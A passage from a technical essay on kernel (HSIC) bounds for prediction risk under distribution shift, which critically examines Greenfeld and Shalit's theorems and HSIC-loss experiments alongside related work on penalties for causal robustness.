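If the residuals are independent of the inputs, the constant correction that is best for the source is also best for every target. This constant is the mean residual for squared error and the median residual for absolute error. If the residuals depend on the inputs, the source constant may be wrong elsewhere. In the length-of-stay example, the mean residual at the source is 0.1 days. Adding it to every prediction lowers the squared error from 1.10 to 1.09 at the source and from 1.50 to 1.41 at the target, but predictions at the target are still 0.4 days too short on average. The same chain of inequalities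 limits this remaining error when the residual is used as the loss. It then bounds how far the mean residual can move, which is the quantity that multiaccuracy controls, and here the bound is $4.444 \times 0.115 = 0.51$ days.

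## When is the kernel bound tight, and when does it say little?

The HSIC bound is exact for a predictor whose errors are independent of its inputs. Suppose the length-of-stay model is right on average at every age, and chance makes each stay a day longer or shorter than predicted. HSIC is then zero, so the bound allows no change in risk, and the mean squared error is 1 at both hospitals. Greenfeld and Shalit contrast this with a bound based on the largest density ratio, which is 5 here. That bound would allow a mean squared error of 5 at the second hospital, although no model could predict these stays better.

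It is easy to find a tighter bound than the one from the largest ratio, though. When the conditional risk $m$ is the same at every input, the bound from the chi-square divergence and the standard deviation of $m$ is also zero, and the worst subpopulation of any size has the same risk as the whole population. The advantage of HSIC over these bounds is that it doesn't require estimating $m$.

The HSIC bound is loose for a model that is nearly right, because it covers many losses. If the predictions for patients aged 80 and over are 0.1 days too short, the squared error rises by only 0.004 at the second hospital. With the same kernels as before, the bound on the increase is 0.040. It can't be lower, because it also covers the average residual, which rises by 0.04 days. Halving the distance between the model and the true function cuts the change in squared error to a quarter but only halves root-HSIC.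 The bound of 0.040 is still far below the increase of 4.0 that the largest ratio allows.

### Bounded ratios with infinite norm

These tighter results cover fewer targets. In an example from Greenfeld and Shalit, the input is a positive whole number $k$, with source probability proportional to $1/k^2$ and target probability proportional to $1/(k+1)^2$. The density ratio is

$$w(k) = 2.55\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^2,$$

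which rises from 0.64 towards 2.55. It never differs from 1 by more than 1.55, so a bound by the largest ratio applies. But with the kernel that is 1 for equal inputs and 0 otherwise, the squared norm of $w - 1$ is the sum of $(w(k)-1)^2$ over all $k$. The terms approach $1.55^2$ instead of zero, so the norm is infinite. Greenfeld and Shalit conclude that their target set is strictly smaller and their bound correspondingly more informative.

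Their conclusion is right, but their example fails if the bound allows any constant to be subtracted from the ratio. Subtracting 2.55 instead of 1 leaves terms that shrink like $1/k^2$, and the norm is then 3.47. A better example is one in which even numbers make up a quarter of source cases and half of target cases. The ratio is then 2 for every even number and 0.667 for every odd one. No constant is close to both values, so the norm is always infinite. The risk can still at most double, because the ratio never exceeds 2.

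### What a Gaussian kernel leaves out

With a Gaussian kernel and a continuous input, much simpler ratios, such as polynomials, have no finite norm. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006) characterized the functions in the Gaussian RKHS in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. If the set of possible inputs includes an interval, the only polynomial in the space is zero. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, credit the result for constants to a 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann and the extension to all polynomials to a 2010 paper by Minh, and they extend it to many other very smooth kernels.

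This is because every function in the space is analytic, so its values on any interval determine it everywhere. Each function is also a limit of weighted sums of bell curves and, like them, falls to zero far away. A function in the space that equalled 1 on an interval would equal 1 everywhere, which contradicts its falling to zero.

Read literally, the theorems of Greenfeld and Shalit then exclude the most basic cases. Theorem 6 does not cover a target with no shift, because the density ratio is the constant 1. Theorem 3 and Corollary 7 do not cover continuous residuals, because the residual RKHS would have to contain polynomials. Yet Greenfeld and Shalit used Gaussian kernels in their experiments. If the inputs take only finitely many values, such as ages in whole years, the RKHS does contain every function, but the norms can be very large.

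Subtracting a constant $a$ from the ratio, as in the preceding section, adds the target with no shift to the target set, but the set still excludes some reasonable targets. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for patients over 80, and the age mix among younger patients stays the same. The ratio is then constant below 80 and changes only above it. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so the target set cannot contain such a ratio.

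Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that such strong smoothness is rarely if ever realistic. Their subject is Gaussian process regression. In one of their examples, the Gaussian model is fitted to observations from one corner of a square and gives almost no uncertainty about the function in a nearby region without data. They also show that the kernel matrices become practically impossible to invert, but this doesn't affect HSIC, which requires no inversion.

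### Why the "closure" doesn't help

Greenfeld and Shalit allow $f^* - h$ and the square function to be in the "closure" of a space, meaning that functions in the space can approximate them arbitrarily closely. *A Kernelization-Based Approach to Nonparametric Binary Choice Models* (2024) notes that the closure of the Gaussian RKHS contains every continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. But the bound multiplies root-HSIC by a norm, and the norms of the approximating functions grow without limit.

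Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives a family of functions that illustrates this. For a kernel of width $\sigma$, the bell curve $\exp(-\mu(x-c)^2/(2\sigma^2))$ is in the kernel's space exactly when $0 < \mu < 2$. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the curve flattens towards the constant 1, but its norm, which for a single input is $(\mu(2-\mu))^{-1/4}$, goes to infinity. For ages from 50 to 90, with a kernel ten years wide and the curve centred at 70, a curve within 1% of the constant has norm 3.2, one within 0.01% has norm 10, and one within 0.0001% has norm 32.

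Other approximating functions may have smaller norms, but they can't avoid the problem. Every function $s$ with norm at most $M$ satisfies

$$\Big|\sum_i a_i\, s(z_i)\Big| \le M\,\Big\|\sum_i a_i\,\phi(z_i)\Big\|$$

for all points $z_i$ and weights $a_i$, and conversely any function that satisfies this is in the space with norm at most $M$. The inequality still holds in the limit. Hence a limit of functions with norm at most $M$ is already in the space, and allowing limits adds nothing. Without a cap on the norm, the closure adds many functions, but the bound for them is infinite.

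An approximation can still be useful if the bound includes its error. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any function $s$ in the input RKHS,

$$|R_Q(h) - R_P(h)| \le \|s\|\,\|\ell - b\|\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}} + \mathbb{E}_P\,|w(X) - a - s(X)|.$$

For the new ward, $s$ could be nearly flat below 80 and rise smoothly above it. A closer fit lowers the second term but raises the first, so the best choice of $s$ depends on how small root-HSIC is.

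### Kernels that contain the right functions

Another way to cover constants is to add 1 to the kernel, as *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) describes. This doesn't change HSIC, because centring removes any constant from a kernel matrix. If the original space contains no constants, a function $s + c$ has squared norm $\|s\|^2 + c^2$ in the new space. Adding $A$ instead of 1 changes this to $\|s\|^2 + c^2/A$. As $A$ grows, the $c^2/A$ term goes to zero, which gives the same result as subtracting the constant.

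For squared loss, one can add $rr' + r^2r'^2$ to the Gaussian residual kernel, so that the functions $r$ and $r^2$ each have norm 1. *Adaptive Learning in Cartesian Product of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2014) combines linear and Gaussian kernels in a similar way for regression. HSIC for a sum of residual kernels is the sum of the separate HSICs, so the added terms raise HSIC by exactly the amount due to variation in the average residual and average squared residual with the input. Large residuals strongly influence these terms, so the estimate becomes less stable when the noise has heavy tails.

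Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn kernels, which generate spaces of functions with limited smoothness. The simplest is $k(x,x') = e^{-|x-x'|/L}$. For a single input between $a$ and $b$, its norm is

$$\|f\|^2 = \frac{f(a)^2 + f(b)^2}{2} + \frac12\int_a^b \Big(L\,f'(x)^2 + \frac{f(x)^2}{L}\Big)\,dx.$$

For ages from 50 to 90 and $L = 10$, the constant 1 has norm 1.73. A ratio that is flat up to 80 and then rises linearly also has a finite norm, but a ratio that jumps is still outside the space. Squared loss has a finite norm if the residuals are bounded. The kernel is still characteristic, so zero HSIC implies independence.

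With many inputs, even these spaces require a lot of smoothness. A Sobolev space contains the functions whose derivatives up to some order are square-integrable. According to *A Structure-Preserving Kernel Method for Learning Hamiltonian Systems* (2024), it is an RKHS if that order exceeds half the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the ratio must therefore have square-integrable derivatives up to an order greater than ten.

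### When the best predictor's errors depend on the inputs

A good kernel doesn't help if the noise depends on the input. The bound is then positive even for the best predictor. For the perfect stroke model in the preceding section, it was positive because some patients' outcomes are harder to predict than others.

Minimising HSIC can then favour the wrong function. In the length-of-stay example, every younger patient might stay exactly as long as the model predicts, while older patients leave a day earlier than their average in 80% of cases and four days later in 20%. The correct model predicts the average, which gives older patients residuals of $-1$ and 4. A model that predicts a day less for them gives residuals of 0 and 5, so most of their residuals match those of the younger patients. With a Gaussian residual kernel one day wide, the second model's HSIC is about a ninth of the correct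 model's. Yet its squared error for older patients is 5 instead of 4, and the usual correction from source data adds only 0.1 days to every prediction.

Classification almost always involves noise of this kind, so Greenfeld and Shalit justify using HSIC for it differently. For cross-entropy loss, the residual is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output before it is converted to probabilities. If the residuals are independent of the inputs, the gradients contain no information about the inputs. But independence is stronger than necessary, because correct probabilities already make the average gradient zero for every group of patients, so no group provides a reason to change the model. Independence is a more suitable goal when the inputs nearly determine the label, as they do for legible digits.

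### Unknown norms, missing inputs and small samples

A developer who has never seen the target can't calculate the norm of its density ratio, but can work backwards from the highest acceptable risk, as with the worst subpopulation. In the stroke example, the source risk is 0.085 and root-HSIC is 0.0315. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.15, the bound guarantees that the target risk stays within it for every density ratio that, after subtracting a constant, has norm at most $(0.15 - 0.085)/0.0315 = 2.06$. This corresponds to a hospital where 29% of patients are 80 or over. The norm is easy to translate into a share of patients when there are two age groups, but it has no such simple meaning with many inputs and a Gaussian kernel.

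Support mismatch requires a separate allowance. If a share $\pi$ of target patients have inputs that the source never produces, and the loss is at most 1, the kernel bound can apply to the remaining patients:

$$R_Q(h) \le (1-\pi)\big(R_P(h) + M_F M_G\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}\big) + \pi.$$

Here $M_F$ bounds the norm of the density ratio only for those remaining patients. If the squared error has no upper limit, a small share of unfamiliar patients can raise the risk by any amount.

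Sampling error also prevents the estimated bound from reaching zero. For the perfect length-of-stay model, 1,000 source patients typically give an estimated bound of about 0.04. This is as large as the true bound for the model that is off by a tenth of a day, so the two models can't be reliably distinguished with a sample of this size. Kalinke and Szabó proved that, for two single variables and Gaussian kernels of width 1, the worst-case error in root-HSIC is at least $0.096/\sqrt{n}$. The bound multiplies this error by the norms $M_F$ and $M_G$.

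The available guarantee is weaker when the predictor was trained on the same data used to estimate HSIC. Theorem 8 of Greenfeld and Shalit bounds the error in estimated HSIC to order $n^{-1/2}$ for all predictors in a class at once. Even if the estimate is close to zero, the true root-HSIC may therefore still be of order $n^{-1/4}$, and halving that margin takes 16 times as much data.

### An exact worst case for squared loss

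*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the slack by restricting the loss to squared loss and the targets to those whose density ratio depends on the input only through the prediction $h(x)$. For example, the second hospital may have more patients with long predicted stays, but the mix of patients with any given prediction does not change.

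Let $U$ be the rank of a patient's prediction, so that $U = 0.3$ if 30% of source patients have a lower one. If predictions have a continuous distribution, $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Let $e(u)$ be the mean squared error at rank $u$, and let

$$\Psi(u) = \int_0^u \big(e(t) - R_P(h)\big)\,dt, \qquad T(h) = \int_0^1 \Psi(u)^2\,du.$$

$\Psi(u)$ is the covariance between the squared error and an indicator for the lowest $u$-fraction of predictions. $T(h)$, the Cramér-von Mises penalty, has the form of a classical statistic that averages the squared difference between two distribution functions. It is zero exactly when the mean squared error is the same at every prediction level.

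Now write the density ratio as $w = 1 + v(U) - \int_0^1 v(t)\,dt$, where $v(1) = 0$, and measure the size of the shift by $\|v\|^2 = \int_0^1 v'(u)^2\,du$. This is the norm of an RKHS with kernel $1 - \max(u,u')$. Since $\Psi$ is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives

$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \int_0^1 v(u)\big(e(u) - R_P(h)\big)\,du = -\int_0^1 v'(u)\,\Psi(u)\,du \le \|v\|\,\sqrt{T(h)}.$$

Suppose the mean squared error rises linearly from 1 for the shortest predicted stays to 3 for the longest. Then $\sqrt{T(h)} = \sqrt{1/30} \approx 0.183$. For a target whose ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.5 with the rank, $\|v\|$ is 1, so the bound on the increase is 0.183. The actual increase is 0.167.

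Yang and colleagues subtract a cost for large shifts instead of fixing a maximum norm. For any $\lambda > 0$, the expression $-\int v'\Psi - \|v\|^2/(4\lambda)$ is largest when $v' = -2\lambda\Psi$, where it equals $\lambda T(h)$. Hence

$$R_P(h) + \lambda\,T(h) = \sup_v \Big\{R_{Q_v}(h) - \frac{\|v\|^2}{4\lambda}\Big\}.$$

Training with the penalty therefore minimises a worst-case risk in which larger shifts are penalised more. For large $\lambda$, the worst "density ratio" may be negative for some patients, which no real target can produce. The left side is then an upper bound on the worst case over real targets. The two are guaranteed to be equal when $\lambda \le 1/(4\sqrt{T(h)})$, which is 1.37 in the example.

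The penalty is a special case of HSIC, with the kernel $1 - \max(u,u')$ on prediction ranks and $r^2r'^2$ on residuals. It appears without a square root because the guarantee subtracts a term quadratic in the size of the shift. The same argument works for other kernels. If the loss has norm at most $M_G$ up to a constant, the source risk plus $\lambda M_G^2\,\mathrm{HSIC}$ is an upper bound on the target risk minus $\|w-a\|^2/(4\lambda)$. The unsquared norm therefore belongs to a guarantee for shifts up to a fixed size, and the squared norm to one that subtracts a term that grows with the shift.

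The penalty does not detect differences between patients with the same prediction. Suppose stays depend on blood pressure and are a day longer for patients aged 80 and over, but the model uses only blood pressure, which is unrelated to age. Every prediction level then has the same mix of ages and the same squared error of 1.10, so the penalty is zero. At the second hospital, the error is 1.50. HSIC between age and the residuals would reveal that the residuals depend on age. The penalty also does not detect changes in the average residual that leave the mean squared error the same, for example if short stays are a day too short and long stays a day too long.

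### Experiments with the penalty

Yang and colleagues also aim to recover the causal function $g_0$ in $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$. They assume that the noise is independent of $g_0(X)$ but not necessarily of every input, so $X$ may include consequences of the label. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalized solution approaches the lowest-risk predictor among those whose mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. This is the causal function if no predictor in that group is correlated with the noise, a condition that can't be verified from the data. When inputs and label are jointly normal, the least-squares predictor's residuals are independent of all the inputs, so the penalty and HSIC are both zero even if the predictor relies on consequences of the label.

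In their first simulation, the label is $2X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is a noisy effect of the label. They chose non-normal noise so that the penalty could work. The table gives mean squared errors over 20 repetitions with 2,000 training examples each.

| Change in how the label affects $X_2$ | Least squares | With penalty, $\lambda = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Sign reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 |
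| Effect doubled, noise tripled | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| Sign reversed, effect doubled | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The penalised model nearly ignored $X_2$, which made it 40% worse without a shift but much better with one. These shifts change $P(Y \mid X)$, so the worst-case identity doesn't cover them. The model did well under them because it recovered the causal function.

The penalty recovered the causal function less fully in a nonlinear simulation with a neural network. The causal function has an error of about 1 under every shift in this simulation. The network's worst error across three shifts fell from 5.01 without the penalty to 2.30 at $\lambda = 5{,}000$, while its error without a shift rose from 0.50 to 1.46. The network came closest to the causal function at $\lambda = 100$ or 500. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing $\lambda$ from the training data.

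Their test on real data uses measurements of gene activity in single cells from a human cell line. The task is to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. The source has 11,485 untreated cells and 1,865 cells in which researchers had suppressed one of these ten genes. The targets are 50 sets of cells in which they had suppressed a gene outside the ten. The comparison includes DRIG, a method that uses differences between several training environments to learn which shifts to expect. The table shows the worst error across the targets, averaged over 20 random subsets of the training data.

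| Suppressed genes in training | Least squares | DRIG | Penalty | DRIG and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With no interventions in the training data, the penalty reduced the worst error by a third. DRIG had lower error than the penalty once the training data contained five interventions, and combining the two gave the lowest error in every row where both were available.

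Two choices in the design favour the new method over least squares. Yang and colleagues selected the 50 targets because least squares, trained on untreated cells, made its largest errors on them. They also chose $\lambda$ for each method using its error on the targets, which a developer couldn't do. With no interventions in training, the best $\lambda$ was always the largest they tried. Suppressing a gene may also change how the other genes relate to each other, so the improvement isn't evidence about covariate shift alone.

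## Does training for independent errors work?

In most published tests, models trained for low HSIC between inputs and residuals have done slightly better than models trained with standard losses. But these results are only weak evidence for the kernel bound, because most of the tested shifts lie outside the target set that the bound covers, and in at least one test the HSIC loss hardly measured dependence on the inputs.

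### Finding the direction of cause and effect

Mooij, Janzing and colleagues introduced the training method in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference* (2009), eleven years before the bound appeared. They used it to work out which of two related variables causes the other. Suppose $Y = f(X) + E$, where the noise $E$ is independent of $X$. A good regression of $Y$ on $X$ then leaves residuals that are independent of $X$, but a regression of $X$ on $Y$ usually leaves residuals that depend on $Y$. For instance, if $Y$ is $X^2$ plus noise, a large value of $Y$ fits both a positive and a negative value of $X$. These two values are further apart when $Y$ is larger, so the residuals of the reverse regression are more spread out there.

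An analyst can fit both regressions, test each set of residuals for independence and choose the direction that passes. Hoyer and colleagues had already proposed this procedure and proved that it works for almost all pairs of variables with additive noise. One exception is a linear relation in which the cause and the noise are both normal. Mooij and colleagues objected that the procedure benefits from non-normal noise, but the usual regression methods assume normal noise. They therefore fitted the function by minimising HSIC plus a penalty on large coefficients.

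One experiment compared HSIC regression, which trains for independent errors, with least squares and Gaussian process regression on 300 points with $Y = X^2 + E$. With normal noise, the residuals from all three methods passed the independence test. With exponential noise, only HSIC regression passed, with a p-value of 0.55, compared with 0.001 for least squares and 0.003 for Gaussian process regression. The 0.55 is inflated because the test used the same points on which the regression had minimised HSIC. The true noise had a p-value of only 0.24.

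On eight real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature, HSIC regression gave the right direction for six, the wrong direction for one and no decision for one. Least squares and Gaussian process regression each gave the right direction for five and no decision for three. Only four of HSIC regression's six correct answers were clear, with exactly one direction passing the test at the 0.01 level. In the fifth both directions passed and in the sixth both failed, so the higher p-value decided the answer in those two cases.

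### The HSIC-loss

Greenfeld and Shalit turned this regression into a general training method, the HSIC-loss, which works for neural networks:

1. Draw a mini-batch of $m$ labelled source examples.
2. Compute the residuals $r_i = y_i - h_\theta(x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
3. Compute two $m \times m$ kernel matrices, $K$ for the inputs and $R$ for the residuals.
4. Compute the loss $\operatorname{tr}(KHRH)/(m-1)^2$, where $H$ is the centring matrix.
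5. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 1 until the loss stops falling.
6. Correct the constant as before, by adding the mean residual over all the source data to every prediction.

This loss compares every pair of examples in a batch of size $m$, so the compute it needs grows with $m^2$, rather than with $m$ as it does for an ordinary loss that sums over examples. It can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

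With linear kernels and a linear model, the method reduces to least squares. The loss is then the squared length of the sample covariance between inputs and residuals, which is zero exactly when the slopes are the least-squares slopes. Kernels such as the Gaussian strengthen the requirement from zero covariance to independence.

Greenfeld and Shalit motivate the loss with the earlier example, in which the label equals the input. Squared error is lower for $h_1(x) = 1$ than for $h_2(x) = x - 0.01$, because $h_1$ is wrong only at the rare input 0. HSIC is lower for $h_2$, because its residual is always 0.01, while the residual of $h_1$ is $-1$ at input 0 and 0 at input 1.

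The algorithm does even better here than the example suggests, because step 6 adds 0.01 to $h_2$ and makes it exactly right. But the HSIC-loss can distinguish the two predictors only if the sample contains some zeros. The squared error favours $h_1$ only if zeros are rarer than 1 in 10,000. At the earlier frequency of 0.00005, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. Both predictors then have constant residuals in the sample, so the estimated HSIC is zero for both. Even with unlimited data, the HSIC of $h_1$ is only $10^{-8}$ with the kernels that are 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise.

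### From the sample to the population

The earlier limit of order $n^{-1/2}$ on the error in estimated HSIC, for every predictor in a class $\mathcal{H}$ at once, comes from Theorem 8 of Greenfeld and Shalit. If kernel values lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\mathrm{HSIC} - \widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}\big| \le 12\,L\,\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

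Here $L$ limits how fast the residual kernel changes with the prediction. The Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$ measures how well the class can match random noise:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For linear functions with limited coefficients and inputs, it shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

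The proof treats each pair of examples as a single example, whose prediction is $h(x) - h(x')$ and whose label is $y - y'$. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *RI-Loss*, object that Rademacher complexity concerns functions of one example, while a kernel compares two. There is a real gap here, because pairs that share an example aren't independent, and the standard theorem requires independent examples. Their replacement splits the kernel into a part that depends on one example at a time and a remainder $f_2$ that depends on both. They bound the remainder with a second-order complexity, which has two random signs in each term:

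$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f} \frac{1}{n^2}\Big|\sum_{i,j} \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,f_2(X_i, X_j)\Big|.$$

The resulting bound still shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so it describes the complexity in more detail but doesn't improve the rate.

Both proofs contain a more serious mistake. They rely on an inequality that limits the error in HSIC to three times the sum of the errors in the average similarity between inputs and the average similarity between residuals (again for kernel values of at most 1). But HSIC also depends on how inputs and residuals are paired. Suppose that the input and the residual are independent coin flips, so the true HSIC is zero, and that in a sample of 1,000 they happen to agree every time, with 500 heads and 500 tails. With the kernels that are 1 for equal values, both average similarities are almost exactly right, so the inequality allows an error of about 0.003, but the estimated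 HSIC is 0.25. Such a sample is extremely unlikely, but the inequality is supposed to hold for every sample.

The rate in Theorem 8 still holds. The same argument works for the products of kernels in the formula for HSIC, using separate, mutually independent groups of up to four examples. This gives a bound of the same form, with a slightly larger constant and $n/4$ in place of $n$ in the complexity term. It also resolves the objection about pairs.

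Wang and colleagues use HSIC for a different purpose, which is to train models that forecast time series. Their loss is

$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda\,\exp\!\big(-\tau\,\mathrm{HSIC}(\text{residuals},\, \text{noise})\big),$$

so it rewards dependence between the residuals and random noise. The algorithm draws new noise for every batch, though, so the true HSIC is zero for every model, and only accidental patterns in the batch can change the second term.

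The loss nevertheless gave a lower squared error than ordinary training in 133 of 160 comparisons across five forecasting models and eight datasets. Much of the gain may not come from HSIC. When one simple model made a long forecast of electricity transformer data, its error was 0.696 after training on squared error, 0.590 after training on absolute error, and 0.582 after training on the new loss. These results are therefore not evidence that making errors independent of inputs helps.

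### Linear regression with 100 inputs

Greenfeld and Shalit ran four experiments with the HSIC-loss, without using any target data in training. In the simplest, the label is a linear function of 100 inputs plus noise. The source inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 1, and the target inputs are normal. The noise is normal, Laplacian (which has heavier tails) or exponential (which is skewed). They trained linear models on 32 to 8,192 examples with squared loss, absolute loss or the HSIC-loss, and repeated each case 20 times.

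Squared loss is the maximum likelihood choice for normal noise, and absolute loss for Laplacian noise. The HSIC-loss performed about as well as the maximum likelihood choice in both cases, and better on the target than losses that didn't match the noise, especially with few examples. Greenfeld and Shalit give these results as graphs and see them as support for the worst-case theorem, since the method did well without information about the target.

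But the theorem doesn't cover this shift, because the source never produces an input outside the range from $-1$ to 1. If the target inputs are standard normal, the chance that all 100 fall within that range is about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. If they are normal with the same variance as the source inputs, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. So almost every target example lies outside the source's support.

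The experiment also can't separate robustness to shift from accuracy on the source. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, a model with coefficients $b$ has a squared error of

$$s^2\,\|b - \beta\|^2 + \text{noise variance},$$

where $\beta$ holds the true coefficients, apart from any error in the constant. The variance is $1/3$ at the source and 1 for a standard normal target, so the avoidable error triples for every method. Whichever method estimates the coefficients best has the lowest error on both distributions. The experiment shows that the HSIC-loss copes with different kinds of noise, as Mooij and colleagues intended.

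It is doubtful whether dependence on the inputs played any part in this. Greenfeld and Shalit used a Gaussian kernel with its parameter set to 1 for the inputs. Two random source inputs typically have a squared distance of 67, so their kernel value is $e^{-67}$, or $e^{-33}$ under the other common definition of the width. The matrix $K$ is then practically the identity, and the loss simplifies to

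$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHRH)}{(m-1)^2} = \frac{1 - \bar{k}}{m-1},$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average residual kernel over all pairs of different examples in the batch. The inputs now matter only through the residuals. Unless the inputs were rescaled first, the method simply made the residuals as similar to each other as possible. This is still a sensible way to fit a model when the noise is independent of the inputs, because any error in the coefficients spreads the residuals out. A Gaussian kernel also gives little weight to outliers, which may explain why the method did well with several kinds of noise.

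Batches of 64 or 128 gave considerably worse results than batches of 32, although larger batches should help because the bias of the estimated HSIC shrinks like $1/m$, where $m$ is the batch size. Greenfeld and Shalit leave the reason open. A possible reason is that the simplified loss is proportional to $1/(m-1)$, so going from 32 to 128 examples cuts it to about a quarter, while the penalty on large coefficients stays the same. Unless the penalty shrinks too, the coefficients end up too small. Larger batches also mean fewer training steps per pass through the data.

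### Bike rentals by season

The next experiment uses 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals over two years. A linear model predicts the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. It trains on three seasons of a year and predicts rentals in the fourth. The table shows the variance of the residuals in the held-out season, averaged over 100 runs, each on a random 80% of the data. Anchor regression uses data from different sources to anticipate shifts, and Surgery uses knowledge of which variables cause which.

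| Season left out | Least squares | Anchor regression | Surgery | HSIC-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 22.9 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
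| Year 2, season 4 | 38.7 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 38.6 |
| Average | 29.9 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 29.9 |

Greenfeld and Shalit report that the HSIC-loss did best in six of the eight seasons, counting one tie with anchor regression. Most of its advantages are tiny, and the two seasons in which it did worse show some of the largest differences. Averaged over all eight seasons, the HSIC-loss and least squares have the same variance. The results still fit the aim of limiting the worst case, since the HSIC-loss did best in the hardest season (40.8 against 41.5 for anchor regression) and worse in the easiest one (16.0 against 15.4).

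With only eight seasons, this could be chance. The standard errors are at most 0.07, but they come from resampling the same records, so they measure how much the result depends on which hours the sample includes, not how much it would vary across other years.

Variance also leaves out any constant error. A model that predicts 50 rentals too many in every hour has residuals with zero variance. The model trained with the HSIC-loss gets its constant from the three source seasons, and that constant may be wrong for the fourth. The table therefore doesn't show which method had the lowest squared error on the target, which is the quantity the bound concerns.

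### Rotated digits

In the third test, Greenfeld and Shalit trained networks on 10,000 upright handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and tested them on digits rotated by a random angle of up to 45 degrees in either direction. They compared the HSIC-loss with cross-entropy for a convolutional network and for plain networks with two or four hidden layers of various sizes. They trained each network 20 times, with seven passes through the data each time. Every network lost a lot of accuracy on the rotated digits, but those trained with the HSIC-loss lost less.

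Here the input kernel was probably informative, because its width was based on typical distances between images. But upright training data contain hardly any digits tilted by 40 degrees, so the shift is again mostly support mismatch. Residuals that are independent of the input on upright digits could have any distribution on tilted ones. The HSIC-loss may have led the networks to rely on features that rotation changes little, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

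### Cell images from a new microscope

The most realistic test uses 64-by-64-pixel images of mouse cells. Each cell has one of seven fluorescent proteins, and an 11-layer network has to identify the protein. The source has 41,456 images, and the four test sets differ from it by increasing amounts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighting each protein equally. "Five crops" means the network averages its predictions over five cut-outs of each image.

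| Training loss | Held-out source images | Same plates, other wells | Other plates and days | Other day and microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.4 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| HSIC-loss | 99.2 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| Cross-entropy, five crops | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| HSIC-loss, five crops | 99.2 | 98.9 | 93.4 | 95.4 |

With five crops, training with the HSIC-loss led to about 15% fewer errors on the new microscope than training with cross-entropy, and to higher accuracy on every test set. At the time, this was the best published result on the harder sets. However, about half of the improvement appears on held-out source images, where there is no shift. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points between those images and the new microscope with the HSIC-loss, and by 4.2 points with cross-entropy. This 0.4-point difference is small, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between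 training runs. The cross-entropy figures with five crops also come from an earlier paper by other researchers, and the HSIC-loss had its own learning rate.

The input kernel may have been uninformative here too, since Greenfeld and Shalit set its width to 1. With 4,096 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, two images that differ by 0.1 at every pixel have a squared distance of 41. Their kernel value is close to zero, so $K$ is again nearly the identity unless the pixel values were much smaller. The loss would then be lowest when the residual is the same on every image, which the network can achieve by classifying them all correctly and with confidence. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit, so a few odd or mislabelled images can't dominate training. That could improve accuracy without making errors more independent of the inputs. Training with $K$ replaced by the identity would show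 which explanation is right.

No independent group seems to have repeated these four experiments. The closest later evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested a special case of the HSIC penalty on gene activity. It improved results, but again under shifts that its guarantee may not cover.

### Independence from instruments

Other methods apply HSIC to different pairs of variables. Miklautz and colleagues reduce the dependence between a network's inputs and one of its hidden layers to protect the network against adversarial changes to irrelevant parts of an image. In *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022) make the residuals independent of a third variable rather than of the inputs.

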